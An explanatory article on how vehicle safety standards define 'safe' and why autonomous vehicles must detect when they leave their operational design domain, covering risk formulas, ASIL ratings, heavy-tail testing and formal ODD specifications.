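# Safety definitions for autonomous systems that must detect when they leave their intended operating conditions

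## How safety standards define a safe system

Safety standards usually define a machine as safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A person then keeps the machine in that environment. For example, a pilot flies around a storm, and a driver pulls over when the fog gets too thick. An autonomous system has nobody at the controls to do this, so it must detect that conditions have changed and respond acceptably. Current definitions of "safe" mostly leave out this requirement.

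A developer might approve a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) for dry roads and light rain. If a storm then breaks on a day forecast to be sunny, visibility could drop to a few car lengths. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use a sudden torrent of rain on such a day as an example of a condition that designers can foresee but that still arrives unexpectedly. They argue that existing definitions of safety do not properly cover this situation.

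Engineers have names for most of what happens in the robotaxi example. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving while it is active. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it was designed to operate, such as road type, weather and speed. An ODD exit is the moment when real conditions stop meeting the ODD, as they do here when the rain passes the limit. A runtime monitor, if the car has one, checks during operation whether the system or its surroundings are still within stated limits. A fallback is the response, by the system or by a human, when normal driving can no longer continue; here it might be a slow drive to the kerb. These terms describe parts and events, and it depends on the standard the developer follows which term makes noticing the storm part of what it means for the robotaxi to be safe.

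### Who writes the standards

A safety standard is a published document that sets out definitions, requirements and guidance for a class of products. Committees draft the text and then vote on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a standard only when at least 75% of the bodies that vote approve it. ISO publishes ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, whose vocabulary part is *Road vehicles* (2018).

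The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works in a similar way, through national committees. The foreword to its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which engineers call IEC 61508, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. The IEC leaves certification of compliance to independent bodies.

UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous vehicles, comes from the American non-profit Underwriters Laboratories. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the committee that approved it included equipment developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, assessors, academics and officials from US state and federal government. Koopman, who co-wrote the 2024 paper's criticism of UL 4600, votes on that committee and contributed much of the standard's content.

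The UK Ministry of Defence includes its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), or Def Stan 00-56, in contracts, and suppliers who sign them must comply with it.

### IEC 61508: equipment in a known installation

Much of the vocabulary in the vehicle standards comes from IEC 61508, which covers functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related control systems and other protective measures working correctly. The "equipment under control" is the machinery or plant that could hurt someone. In a chemical works, this might be a reactor, and the safety-related system might consist of a pressure sensor, a controller and a relief valve. Functional safety then depends on the valve opening when the pressure rises.

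Safety standards define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.

ISO 26262 and Def Stan 00-56 repeat the definition of risk almost unchanged, and UL 4600 keeps its form. It can be written as R = f(P, S), where P is the probability of the harm and S is its severity. The definition does not specify the function f, but a common choice is R = P × S, which gives the expected amount of harm. With this choice, a one-in-a-million chance per hour of injuring ten people carries the same risk as a one-in-100,000 chance per hour of injuring one. P depends heavily on the surroundings, although the formula has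 no separate symbol for them. An estimate of P for light rain is therefore of very little use for estimating P in a cloudburst.

This problem is manageable for the equipment that IEC 61508 mostly deals with. The standard defines "environment" as all the relevant parameters that can affect functional safety "in the specific application under consideration", including the physical, legal and maintenance environment. A reactor stays in one place, so engineers can survey the site. The standard also covers transport equipment, which moves, but the analysis still begins with an application that somebody has specified.

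Its numerical targets also apply only to safety functions that engineers have already identified. If nobody listed "detect a storm" among the robotaxi's safety functions, no target applies to storm detection. For a listed function that the plant rarely calls on, engineers can claim an average probability of dangerous failure no lower than 1 in 100,000 demands for a single system. For one that works continuously, the limit is one dangerous failure per billion hours.

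The standard also defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. A note to the definition adds that in some situations a safe state exists only while something continuously controls the equipment. This applies to a car at speed. An operator can safely shut down many industrial processes, but a robotaxi that cuts its power on a wet motorway becomes more dangerous.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448: absence of unreasonable risk

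ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles and narrows its definitions of harm and hazard. Harm is limited to physical injury or damage to people's health, so damage to property or the environment no longer counts. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", the system under analysis. Koopman and Widen take the item to be the autonomous vehicle and the infrastructure that supports it while it runs.

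The definition of risk follows the IEC formula. Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which has become the automotive industry's usual definition.

This chain of definitions depends on the term "malfunctioning behaviour", which means a failure or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. In the storm, the cameras, computers and brakes may all be working as designed. ISO 26262 would apply if the engineers had specified a storm detector and it broke. But without that specification there is no malfunction, and therefore no hazard in the standard's sense, so the standard's definition of safety does not cover the danger from the storm. The committee knew that its definition of "hazard" was narrow. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard, reproduces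 a note that restricts the definition to the ISO 26262 series and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general one.

ISO 26262 accounts for a vehicle's surroundings through the "operational situation", a scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life. A hazard combined with such a situation makes a hazardous event, and analysts rate these events to decide how demanding the safety requirements must be. The ratings include controllability, which is roughly how well the people involved could avert the harm. According to Koopman and Widen, companies in practice list hazards, analyse each one, and reduce each until none presents an unreasonable risk, then deem the vehicle safe. The evidence comes from development work, and the industry presumes a vehicle safe once it enters series production.

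ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses dangers that vehicles cause even when nothing has broken. It covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It keeps the ISO 26262 definitions of risk and safety but adds functional insufficiency as a source of danger. This can be an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology reaches a limit. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The standard therefore changes the definition of hazard to refer to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, whatever the cause.

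The storm fits this vocabulary much better. The rain is the triggering condition, and water on a lens or in the path of a laser beam limits what the sensors can detect. Developers who follow the standard look for hazardous scenarios, including ones they did not know about at the start, and keep reducing them until no unreasonable risk remains. The standard lists restricting functions and handing over authority among the ways to improve a design.

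ISO 21448 also includes the operational design domain (ODD) in its definitions, as the specific conditions under which the system is meant to function. This helps because developers must now name those conditions. It also limits the safety claim to them, so the claim does not cover a storm outside the ODD. Whether a missed ODD exit counts as a functional insufficiency depends on whether monitoring the ODD boundary is part of the intended function or someone else's responsibility, which the definition leaves open.

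### UL 4600 and Def Stan 00-56: the safety case

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the current UL 4600, assumes that no human supervises the driving. It is the civilian standard closest to the robotaxi's situation. It replaces "harm" with "loss", a substantive adverse outcome that can range from property or environmental damage to animal injury to human death. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a loss event.

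In the ISO 26262 practice that Koopman and Widen describe, each hazard passes or fails separately, with no explicit requirement to work out the vehicle's overall risk. UL 4600 addresses the item's overall risk and highly recommends summing the individual risks. Suppose a company sets a ceiling of one serious injury per ten million hours for any single hazard and finds forty hazards just under it. Each hazard passes, but together they could cause almost forty serious injuries per ten million hours.

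UL 4600 lets the developer decide how much total risk is acceptable. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk at the level of the whole item, as the safety case defines it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The two definitions are circular, because the safety case both determines what "safe" means and is used to show that the vehicle is safe. Koopman and Widen note that this gives latitude to whoever writes the case. As a check, the standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman explains that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

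The definition of a safety case comes from Def Stan 00-56, which still uses nearly the same wording. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The standard defines harm as harm to people, including psychological injury, and "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm.

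Def Stan 00-56 separately defines "operating environment" as the total set of external conditions, natural or induced, "to which a system is exposed at any given moment". The given environment of the safety case, by contrast, is the set of conditions that engineers considered beforehand when arguing that the system is safe. An ODD exit occurs when the operating environment no longer falls within that given environment.

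### Who keeps the system inside the boundary

| Standard | What counts as harm or loss | What "safe" means | How surroundings enter | Edition in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | People, property, environment | Freedom from unacceptable risk | The specific application under consideration | Second, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | People | Absence of unreasonable risk | Operational situations | Second, 2018 |
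| ISO 21448 | As in ISO 26262 | Absence of unreasonable risk, here from functional insufficiencies | ODD | First, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | People, animals, property, environment | Acceptable overall risk, as the safety case defines it | A given environment | Third, 2023 |
| UK Ministry of Defence, Def Stan 00-56 | People | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm | A given environment | Issue 8, 2023 |

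These definitions apply within set operating limits, but none of them makes anyone responsible for keeping the system within those limits. Koopman and Widen point out that engineers have often left this to the judgement of human operators, such as the pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. In Def Stan 00-56, a "command summary" distils the safety case report for the commanding officer or manager who must control the risk in service, so a person still has to enforce the written limits.

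A robotaxi has no such person on board. A remote operator could fill part of the role, and ISO 21448 covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards. But Koopman and Widen treat remote teams as an interim measure, because a large fleet is only practical if people rarely have to step in. By default, the vehicle must therefore enforce the ODD itself. It may have to refuse a trip that would begin outside the ODD. It also needs to respond with acceptable safety when an unforeseen event suddenly puts it outside the ODD. To do so, it must first recognise that it has left, which they consider harder than making the stop. They conclude that a relevant definition of safety must include enforcing the ODD.

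A little probability shows how much can depend on this. The total chance of harm in an hour of driving is

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × P(inside) + P(harm | outside) × P(outside)

where "inside" and "outside" refer to the ODD. A safety case for a given environment is an argument about P(harm | inside). Suppose that figure is one harmful event per ten million hours. Suppose also that the robotaxi spends 0.1% of its time outside the ODD without noticing, and that out there it causes harm once every thousand hours. Over ten million hours the driving inside the ODD then produces about one harmful event and the driving outside it about ten. The numbers are invented, but they show how a sound argument about the inside can miss most of the risk.

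A careful team can probably make up for the gap in these definitions through good engineering. Nothing stops a developer from treating a missed ODD exit as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, and UL 4600 has long lists of prompts about exceptional conditions. But a definition is weak if it protects people only when the reader interprets it generously. Koopman and Widen argue that a company whose main aim is cheap compliance has a strong incentive to read each definition in the way that costs least, though they give no examples of companies doing so.

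The current revisions show little sign of closing the gap. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new general requirements keep the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026) and clarify how artificial intelligence fits into the scope. The IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions adds terms for AI but retains "equipment under control".

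A third edition of ISO 26262 is also in preparation. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of its eighth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), opened on 14 October. The draft still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance, or how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it.

UL 4600 is still in its third edition, which UL Standards & Engagement announced in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*). In 2021, Koopman had expected updates every year or two. ISO 21448 is also under review. It is the more natural place for a change of the two ISO standards, since it already defines the ODD.

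## Malfunctions, missing requirements and the absent driver

ISO 26262 traces every hazard to a malfunction. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. One of their examples is a driving automation system that developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars behaved as programmed, but this was illegal and led to a safety recall in the United States.

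A sensible design can cause the same problem when it is used in the wrong place. On a road with junctions, a function designed for motorways, where no traffic crosses, could drive a car under the side of a crossing lorry even with every sensor and computer working. Koopman and Widen cite several deaths in such crashes, and the manufacturer's response that drivers should avoid these situations themselves. If there is no driver, nobody has that job, and an investigator could search the vehicle for a fault and find none.

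ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which contains the hazard analysis, excludes nominal performance from its scope, although the definition could be read broadly enough to cover a car hitting a lorry, since no designer intends that. Machine learning makes this broad reading harder to apply, because the intent is difficult to pin down. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, observed that training data act as the requirements of a learned system, and asked how anyone would know that the data are complete. If the data include too few people in yellow clothing, a network could fit the data well and still miss a road worker in a yellow jacket.

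These limits mattered less while people did the driving. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, note that functional safety assumes a human driver is in control, and report that vehicle faults caused fewer than 1% of accidents in Great Britain in 2022. ISO 26262 dealt with the faults and left everything else to the driver, which an ADS must now handle itself.

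### How ISO 21448 looks for missing requirements

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) treats electrical failures and functional insufficiencies as separate sources of hazard. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. Koopman and Widen describe a crash that illustrates the standard's terms. A robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. The articulated bus was the triggering condition, and the functional insufficiency was how the tracking software handled a vehicle that bends.

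The method sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Until somebody thinks of articulated buses, the bus crash is an unknown hazardous scenario. Analysis, simulation or road testing can reveal it. The developers can then change the tracking software, or keep the vehicle off bus routes, and test again. They repeat this until the hazardous scenarios they have not found no longer present an unreasonable risk.

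Researchers are still improving the search. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that looks for failures which predefined scenarios miss. It also estimates a crash rate by importance sampling, a method in which engineers stage dangerous encounters much more often than traffic produces them and then correct for the difference:

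P(crash) = average over test runs of [c × p / q]

Here c is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that encounter in real traffic, and q is its probability in the test. If an encounter is a thousand times more common in the test than on the road, each crash in the test counts as a thousandth of a crash. This saves a great deal of driving. However, the engineers need to know p for every encounter, and encounters left out of the test add nothing to the estimate. The test also measures performance inside the ODD, so it gives no crash rate for a vehicle that has left the ODD.

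ISO 21448 allows for further improvements when new hazards turn up after release. Koopman and Widen object that developers must still achieve the absence of unreasonable risk before the first release, and so must already know enough by then. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), the ODD is too complex and open for anyone to anticipate every rare case, yet ISO 21448 requires developers to determine how much those cases add to the remaining risk. UL 4600, by contrast, lets developers expect a vehicle to be acceptably safe while admitting that they are unsure, provided that they use measurements from the road to find what they missed.

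### The heavy-tail argument

How much developers can miss depends on how the risk is spread across kinds of event. The table compares two invented vehicles that each meet an event they cannot handle once every 100,000 miles. It assumes that engineers permanently fix the vehicle's handling of each kind of event the first time they see it.

| | Few kinds of event | Many kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
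| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind arrives once in | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| All kinds together arrive once in | 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Kinds seen in 100 million test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| After the fixes, events arrive once in | About 2.2 billion miles | About 101,000 miles |

Testing transforms the first vehicle and barely changes the second, because fixing 1,000 of 100,000 kinds removes only 1% of the events. In general, if kind i arrives at a rate of rᵢ per mile, the rate that remains after T miles of testing and fixing is

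Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT)

The exponential is the chance that kind i has not yet turned up. For the second vehicle, rT is 0.01, so 99% of the original rate remains. Halving that rate would take about 6.9 billion test miles.

This is called a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of events that are each extremely rare but together make up a substantial part of the risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses a similar example, in which 100,000 kinds of surprise together occur once every million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal 1% of them, and fixing those would lengthen the interval between surprises to only 1.01 million miles. Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

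A large fleet would meet such events every day. Koopman and Wagner estimated that New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drive about 941 million miles a year. At one event every 100,000 miles, a fleet of that size would meet about 9,400 a year. The 1,000 fixes would reduce that to about 9,300.

The figure of 100,000 kinds is plausible because ordinary things can combine in many ways. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, so only the combination is new. Seventeen yes-or-no details of this sort give 131,072 combinations.

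The argument depends on the tail being heavy. Koopman's 2018 slide on the real-world distribution has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and Koopman and Widen also make their argument conditional on a heavy tail. Not every rare event is dangerous, either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that some rare cases are easy to handle even if the system never saw them during development.

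It matters even more whether a fix for one event also works for similar ones. A fix for articulated buses may also work for trams and lorries with trailers. If each of the 1,000 fixes covered fifty kinds of event, they would remove half of the events instead of 1%. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but warns that a heavy tail could still make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by fixing failures found while driving.

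More recently, Koopman has questioned whether retraining reliably fixes even a known problem. The evidence is a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. A single case is weak evidence. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single learned system covers the path from sensor data to driving, but says this is unsettled. The heavy-tail argument is strong against a plan to collect miles and fix failures one at a time, but weaker against a system that generalises well. The 2018 post adds that vehicles will need a way to detect surprises, since neither approach can rule them out.

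### Severity, exposure and controllability

The missing driver also complicates the analysis of faults that ISO 26262 does cover. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

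The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines the requirements and safety measures that engineers must apply. The levels run from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three ratings. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

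Suppose a fault makes the steering pull gently to one side at motorway speed. The resulting crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on fast roads, so the exposure is E4. An attentive driver easily corrects the pull, so the controllability is C1. The total is 8, which gives ASIL B. With no driver to correct it, the same fault becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the result is ASIL D. For potentially fatal events (S3), the full set of results is:

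| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | No ASIL | No ASIL | A |
| E2 | No ASIL | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Meeting the higher levels costs money. Developers often build an ADS on an existing car, and the suppliers of its steering and brakes assumed there would be a driver. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that these older parts must then meet stricter requirements than they were designed for, so engineers have to analyse them again.

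### Controllability with nobody aboard

Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles. Koopman and Wagner had already raised most of the questions about it in 2016. They asked whether full autonomy means zero controllability, whether a passenger would be awake to use the emergency controls, whether developers could take credit for an independent emergency shutdown system, and whether the controllability scale needs a new class, C4.

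The simplest answer is to rate everything C3, which is cautious and easy to audit. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability ratings will generally rise to C3 from automation level 3, at which the car drives itself but can ask a human to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the car needs no human. Engineers can still do the rest of the analysis for a vehicle with no driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) presents a complete ISO 26262 hazard analysis for a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders.

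But if every event is C3, only the last column of the table applies, and the rating no longer helps engineers decide which faults need the most attention. In the steering example, a working ADS might notice the drift and steer back as a driver would, but a blanket C3 does not account for that. Stricter ratings also apply only to malfunctions, so they would not help the robotaxi in the storm.

Another answer is to count the reactions of other people on the road. ISO defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle, according to a note. A pedestrian might step back from the kerb, or the driver behind might brake. The definition therefore still applies to an empty car, but it gives developers little to rely on, because someone in the next lane may have only a second to react to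 a car that drifts towards them. It also seems unfair for a company to claim a lower ASIL because other people can avoid its car.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate answer that splits controllability into two measurable parts. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. They quote ISO's definition as if it mentioned only the driver, which makes the gap look slightly wider than it is.

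Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. Engineers test it by deliberately introducing faults. They record how long the vehicle takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a stable state, as well as where it stops and how often it succeeds. Transferability classes run from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no workable fallback. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, to keep a few lucky tests from inflating the result.

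The paper also compares the fallback that engineers designed with the one that the vehicle can achieve in a particular place:

ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose a truck's developer claims T1 because the truck can pull onto the hard shoulder. On a bridge with no shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2, so ΔT is 1. The developer must then qualify the claim, do more testing, or restrict the ODD to places where the claim holds.

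Predictability measures whether other road users can tell what the vehicle is about to do before they have to react. It covers whether the vehicle moves as people would expect, whether its intention becomes clear in time, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of these four results sets the class, from P0 (best) to P3 (worst). The paper then combines the two parts:

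C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A truck with T1 and P2 therefore gets C2. For an event rated S3 and E4, C2 would correspond to ASIL C, whereas a blanket C3 rating gives ASIL D.

Shinde and colleagues offer this formula as an illustration, and the thresholds for the classes still need calibration. They say the result should inform the official controllability rating, not replace it, so it is unclear how much a good score could lower an ASIL. The reasoning could also become circular, because if a reliable fallback lowers the ASIL, engineers could build the fallback to a lower standard, making it less reliable than the rating assumed. To prevent this, Shinde and colleagues generally forbid developers from counting the same fallback both towards controllability and as the safety measure that satisfies the ASIL.

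This looks like the best of the three answers because it takes into account what a driverless vehicle can demonstrably do. It is less useful for an ODD exit. Shinde and colleagues want the fallback to start when the vehicle leaves its validated ODD, but in their tests an engineer introduces a fault at a known moment. A storm has no such known starting point, and a vehicle that fails to detect it will never begin the transfer.

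### The next edition of ISO 26262

The public records of the third edition mention no change to controllability. The hazard analysis is in Part 3, which ISO plans to rename from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". Work on that part began in October 2024. The comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026. The scope of that draft is restricted to malfunctions, as is the scope of the Part 8 draft.

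The hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, went to ballot on 14 October 2026, the same day as Part 8. The Part 8 ballot runs into January 2027, which fits the forecast in UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

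## How operating limits are written down and who enforces them

A vehicle can detect an ODD exit only if its developers have defined the ODD in terms that the vehicle can measure. For example, they could replace "avoid bad weather" with "no more than 10 millimetres of rain an hour", provided the vehicle has some way to estimate rainfall.

The usual definition of the ODD comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. Shakeri (2024) objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that this definition uses the terms "operating condition" and "restriction" without explaining them, so engineering teams can interpret the same ODD differently.

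### Attributes and permitted values

Standards bodies have tried to reduce this ambiguity by giving developers a common list of attributes. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published one in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883. The list has three groups: scenery, which covers fixed things such as roads, junctions and traffic lights; environmental conditions, which include the weather; and dynamic elements, which include traffic and the vehicle itself. The groups divide further. For example, a drivable area can be a motorway, a minor road or a car park, and a motorway may or may not have active traffic management.

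A developer who lists a general category commits to handling everything in it. Listing "motorways", for example, includes motorways with active traffic management, even if nobody on the team thought about them. The limit on one attribute can also depend on another. In BSI's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain.

PAS 1883 informed an international standard, ISO 34503, published in August 2023. ISO 34503 adds a format for including conditions, excluding them, or allowing them only in certain circumstances. BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard. The 2020 version of PAS 1883 required the ADS to monitor itself and the ODD attributes while driving, but left the details of monitoring out of scope. ISO 34503 also leaves them out, so neither document gives developers an agreed method for checking the limits on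 the road.

### Writing the boundary as a condition

The operational domain is the whole range of surroundings that vehicles can meet, and the ODD is the part of it that a particular vehicle can handle. Shakeri expresses this mathematically. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of attribute values. The specification S is a statement that is either true or false for each combination, and the ODD is the set of combinations that make it true:

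ODD = {x in the operational domain : S(x) is true}

At any moment the vehicle is in one combination, c, called the current operational domain. The vehicle is inside the ODD exactly when S(c) is true. Monitoring the ODD means repeatedly evaluating S(c) from sensor measurements.

Take a vehicle designed for motorways and light to moderate rain, with BSI's two speed limits. Using ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", its specification could be:

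S = (road = motorway) ∧ (rain ≤ 10 mm/h) ∧ (speed ≤ 70 mph) ∧ ¬(rain > 0 ∧ speed > 40 mph)

The last part forbids driving faster than 40 mph in the rain. Five situations give these results:

| Road | Rain (mm/h) | Speed (mph) | Inside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0 | 65 | Yes |
| Motorway | 4 | 65 | No, too fast for rain |
| Motorway | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| Motorway | 25 | 40 | No, too much rain |
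| Minor road | 0 | 40 | No, wrong type of road |

A vehicle doing 65 mph when light rain begins can get back inside the ODD by slowing down. This takes about 5.6 seconds with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, and the ODD condition is false throughout. Shakeri leaves the treatment of such intervals, and of measurement error, to future work. For example, if the rain estimate could be wrong by 2 mm/h, the vehicle would have to treat a reading of 8 mm/h as the limit to be sure the actual rate stays below 10.

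ISO also defines a target operational domain, the set of conditions in which people expect the vehicle to work. For a robotaxi in a city with summer storms, the target domain includes storms whether or not the ODD does. Where the target domain extends beyond the ODD, ISO 34503 calls for measures to reduce the risk.

### Four ways to leave the ODD

A vehicle may be outside its ODD before the trip begins. If 25 mm/h of rain is falling at the depot, the ODD's rain condition is already unmet, and the vehicle can stay parked.

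A vehicle may also leave its operating conditions gradually. If the rain starts at 4 mm/h and grows by 0.3 mm/h every minute, it reaches the 10 mm/h limit after 20 minutes. A vehicle that tracks the rainfall can leave the motorway before then. Under PAS 1883, an imminent change in an attribute can prompt the vehicle to stop, switch to a degraded mode or ask a human to take over.

A cloudburst can take the vehicle outside its operating limits between one reading and the next. The rain might jump from 0 to 25 mm/h in that interval. By the time the condition turns false, the vehicle is already in the storm at 65 mph and has to start its response in conditions it was not designed for.

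The hardest case is something that the specification never mentions. Suppose smoke from a grass fire drifts across a dry motorway. The specification above refers only to road type, rain and speed, so for any amount of smoke

S(motorway, 0 mm/h, 65 mph, smoke) = S(motorway, 0 mm/h, 65 mph, no smoke) = true

The condition does not refer to smoke, so it stays true however thick the smoke gets. Better rain sensors or more frequent checks would not change this.

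Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system allows every value of any attribute that the specification doesn't mention. The opposite rule forbids anything unmentioned, but the vehicle would then have to notice when something unmentioned was present, and the specification gives it no way to do so. Developers could add an attribute such as "unfamiliar object nearby: yes or no", but another part of the system would have to determine its value. Out-of-distribution detection does this by testing whether an input differs from a model's training data.

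Developers can catch some unforeseen conditions by setting limits on effects instead of causes. A minimum sensing range, for example, would cover smoke, fog and spray without naming them. Such a limit probably would not have helped the robotaxi that, as Koopman and Widen report, drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Developers can exclude roadworks once they have thought of them, but if the heavy-tail argument is right, there will always be other conditions they have not thought of.

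ISO accepts that no practical definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything in the target domain, and calls for vehicles to perform fallback manoeuvres when they leave their ODD. This is sensible, but if the written condition doesn't cover smoke, a fallback triggered by that condition won't start when the vehicle enters smoke.

### When the boundary shrinks

The limits can also change while the surroundings stay the same. Suppose the vehicle can handle 10 mm/h of rain with all its sensors working, but only 2 mm/h when dirt covers one of its laser scanners. If the scanner gets dirty while the vehicle is driving in steady rain of 4 mm/h, the vehicle is then outside the conditions it can handle.

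Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed a safety concept for this in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. The vehicle works with a restricted operational domain, a smaller part of the ODD that matches what it can still do. If h is the state of its equipment, the restricted domain can be written as

R(h) = {x in the ODD : the vehicle can handle x in state h}

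When everything works, R(h) is the whole ODD. When the scanner is dirty, R(h) excludes rain above 2 mm/h. The vehicle can therefore adapt its response to the fault. It could keep driving on a dry day, but would have to stop or find shelter in rain above that limit.

Later work has only partly taken up the idea. Shakeri suggests the formal model could describe restricted domains, but leaves this for future research. An annex to ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle under the separate name "operational design conditions". The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements. An ODD written in the standard format could therefore describe the weather in detail without covering the dirty scanner.

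A restricted domain also depends on the vehicle recognising that its sensors have degraded. In March 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), opened an engineering analysis of whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving can detect when poor visibility has degraded it and warn the driver in time. Full Self-Driving requires a human driver to supervise it. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that the inquiry covers more than 3 million cars and follows nine incidents, with two injuries and one death. NHTSA's own form also lists one death, but it lists two injury incidents and only one injury.

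### Drivers as enforcers

When a system leaves its intended operating conditions, either the system or a person has to respond. At automation level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it constantly. BSI advises that drivers should not be able to switch on a level 1 or level 2 feature outside its operational design domain (ODD). Under this advice, the car enforces the limit only by checking it once, before the feature starts, and the human handles everything after that.

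Without such a lock, the limit is only an instruction to the driver, who may ignore it or not know about it. Koopman and Widen want the system itself to guard against such misuse. ISO 21448 already supports part of this, since it defines performance insufficiency to include an inability to deal with "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse". A driver who has stopped watching the road is a likely example.

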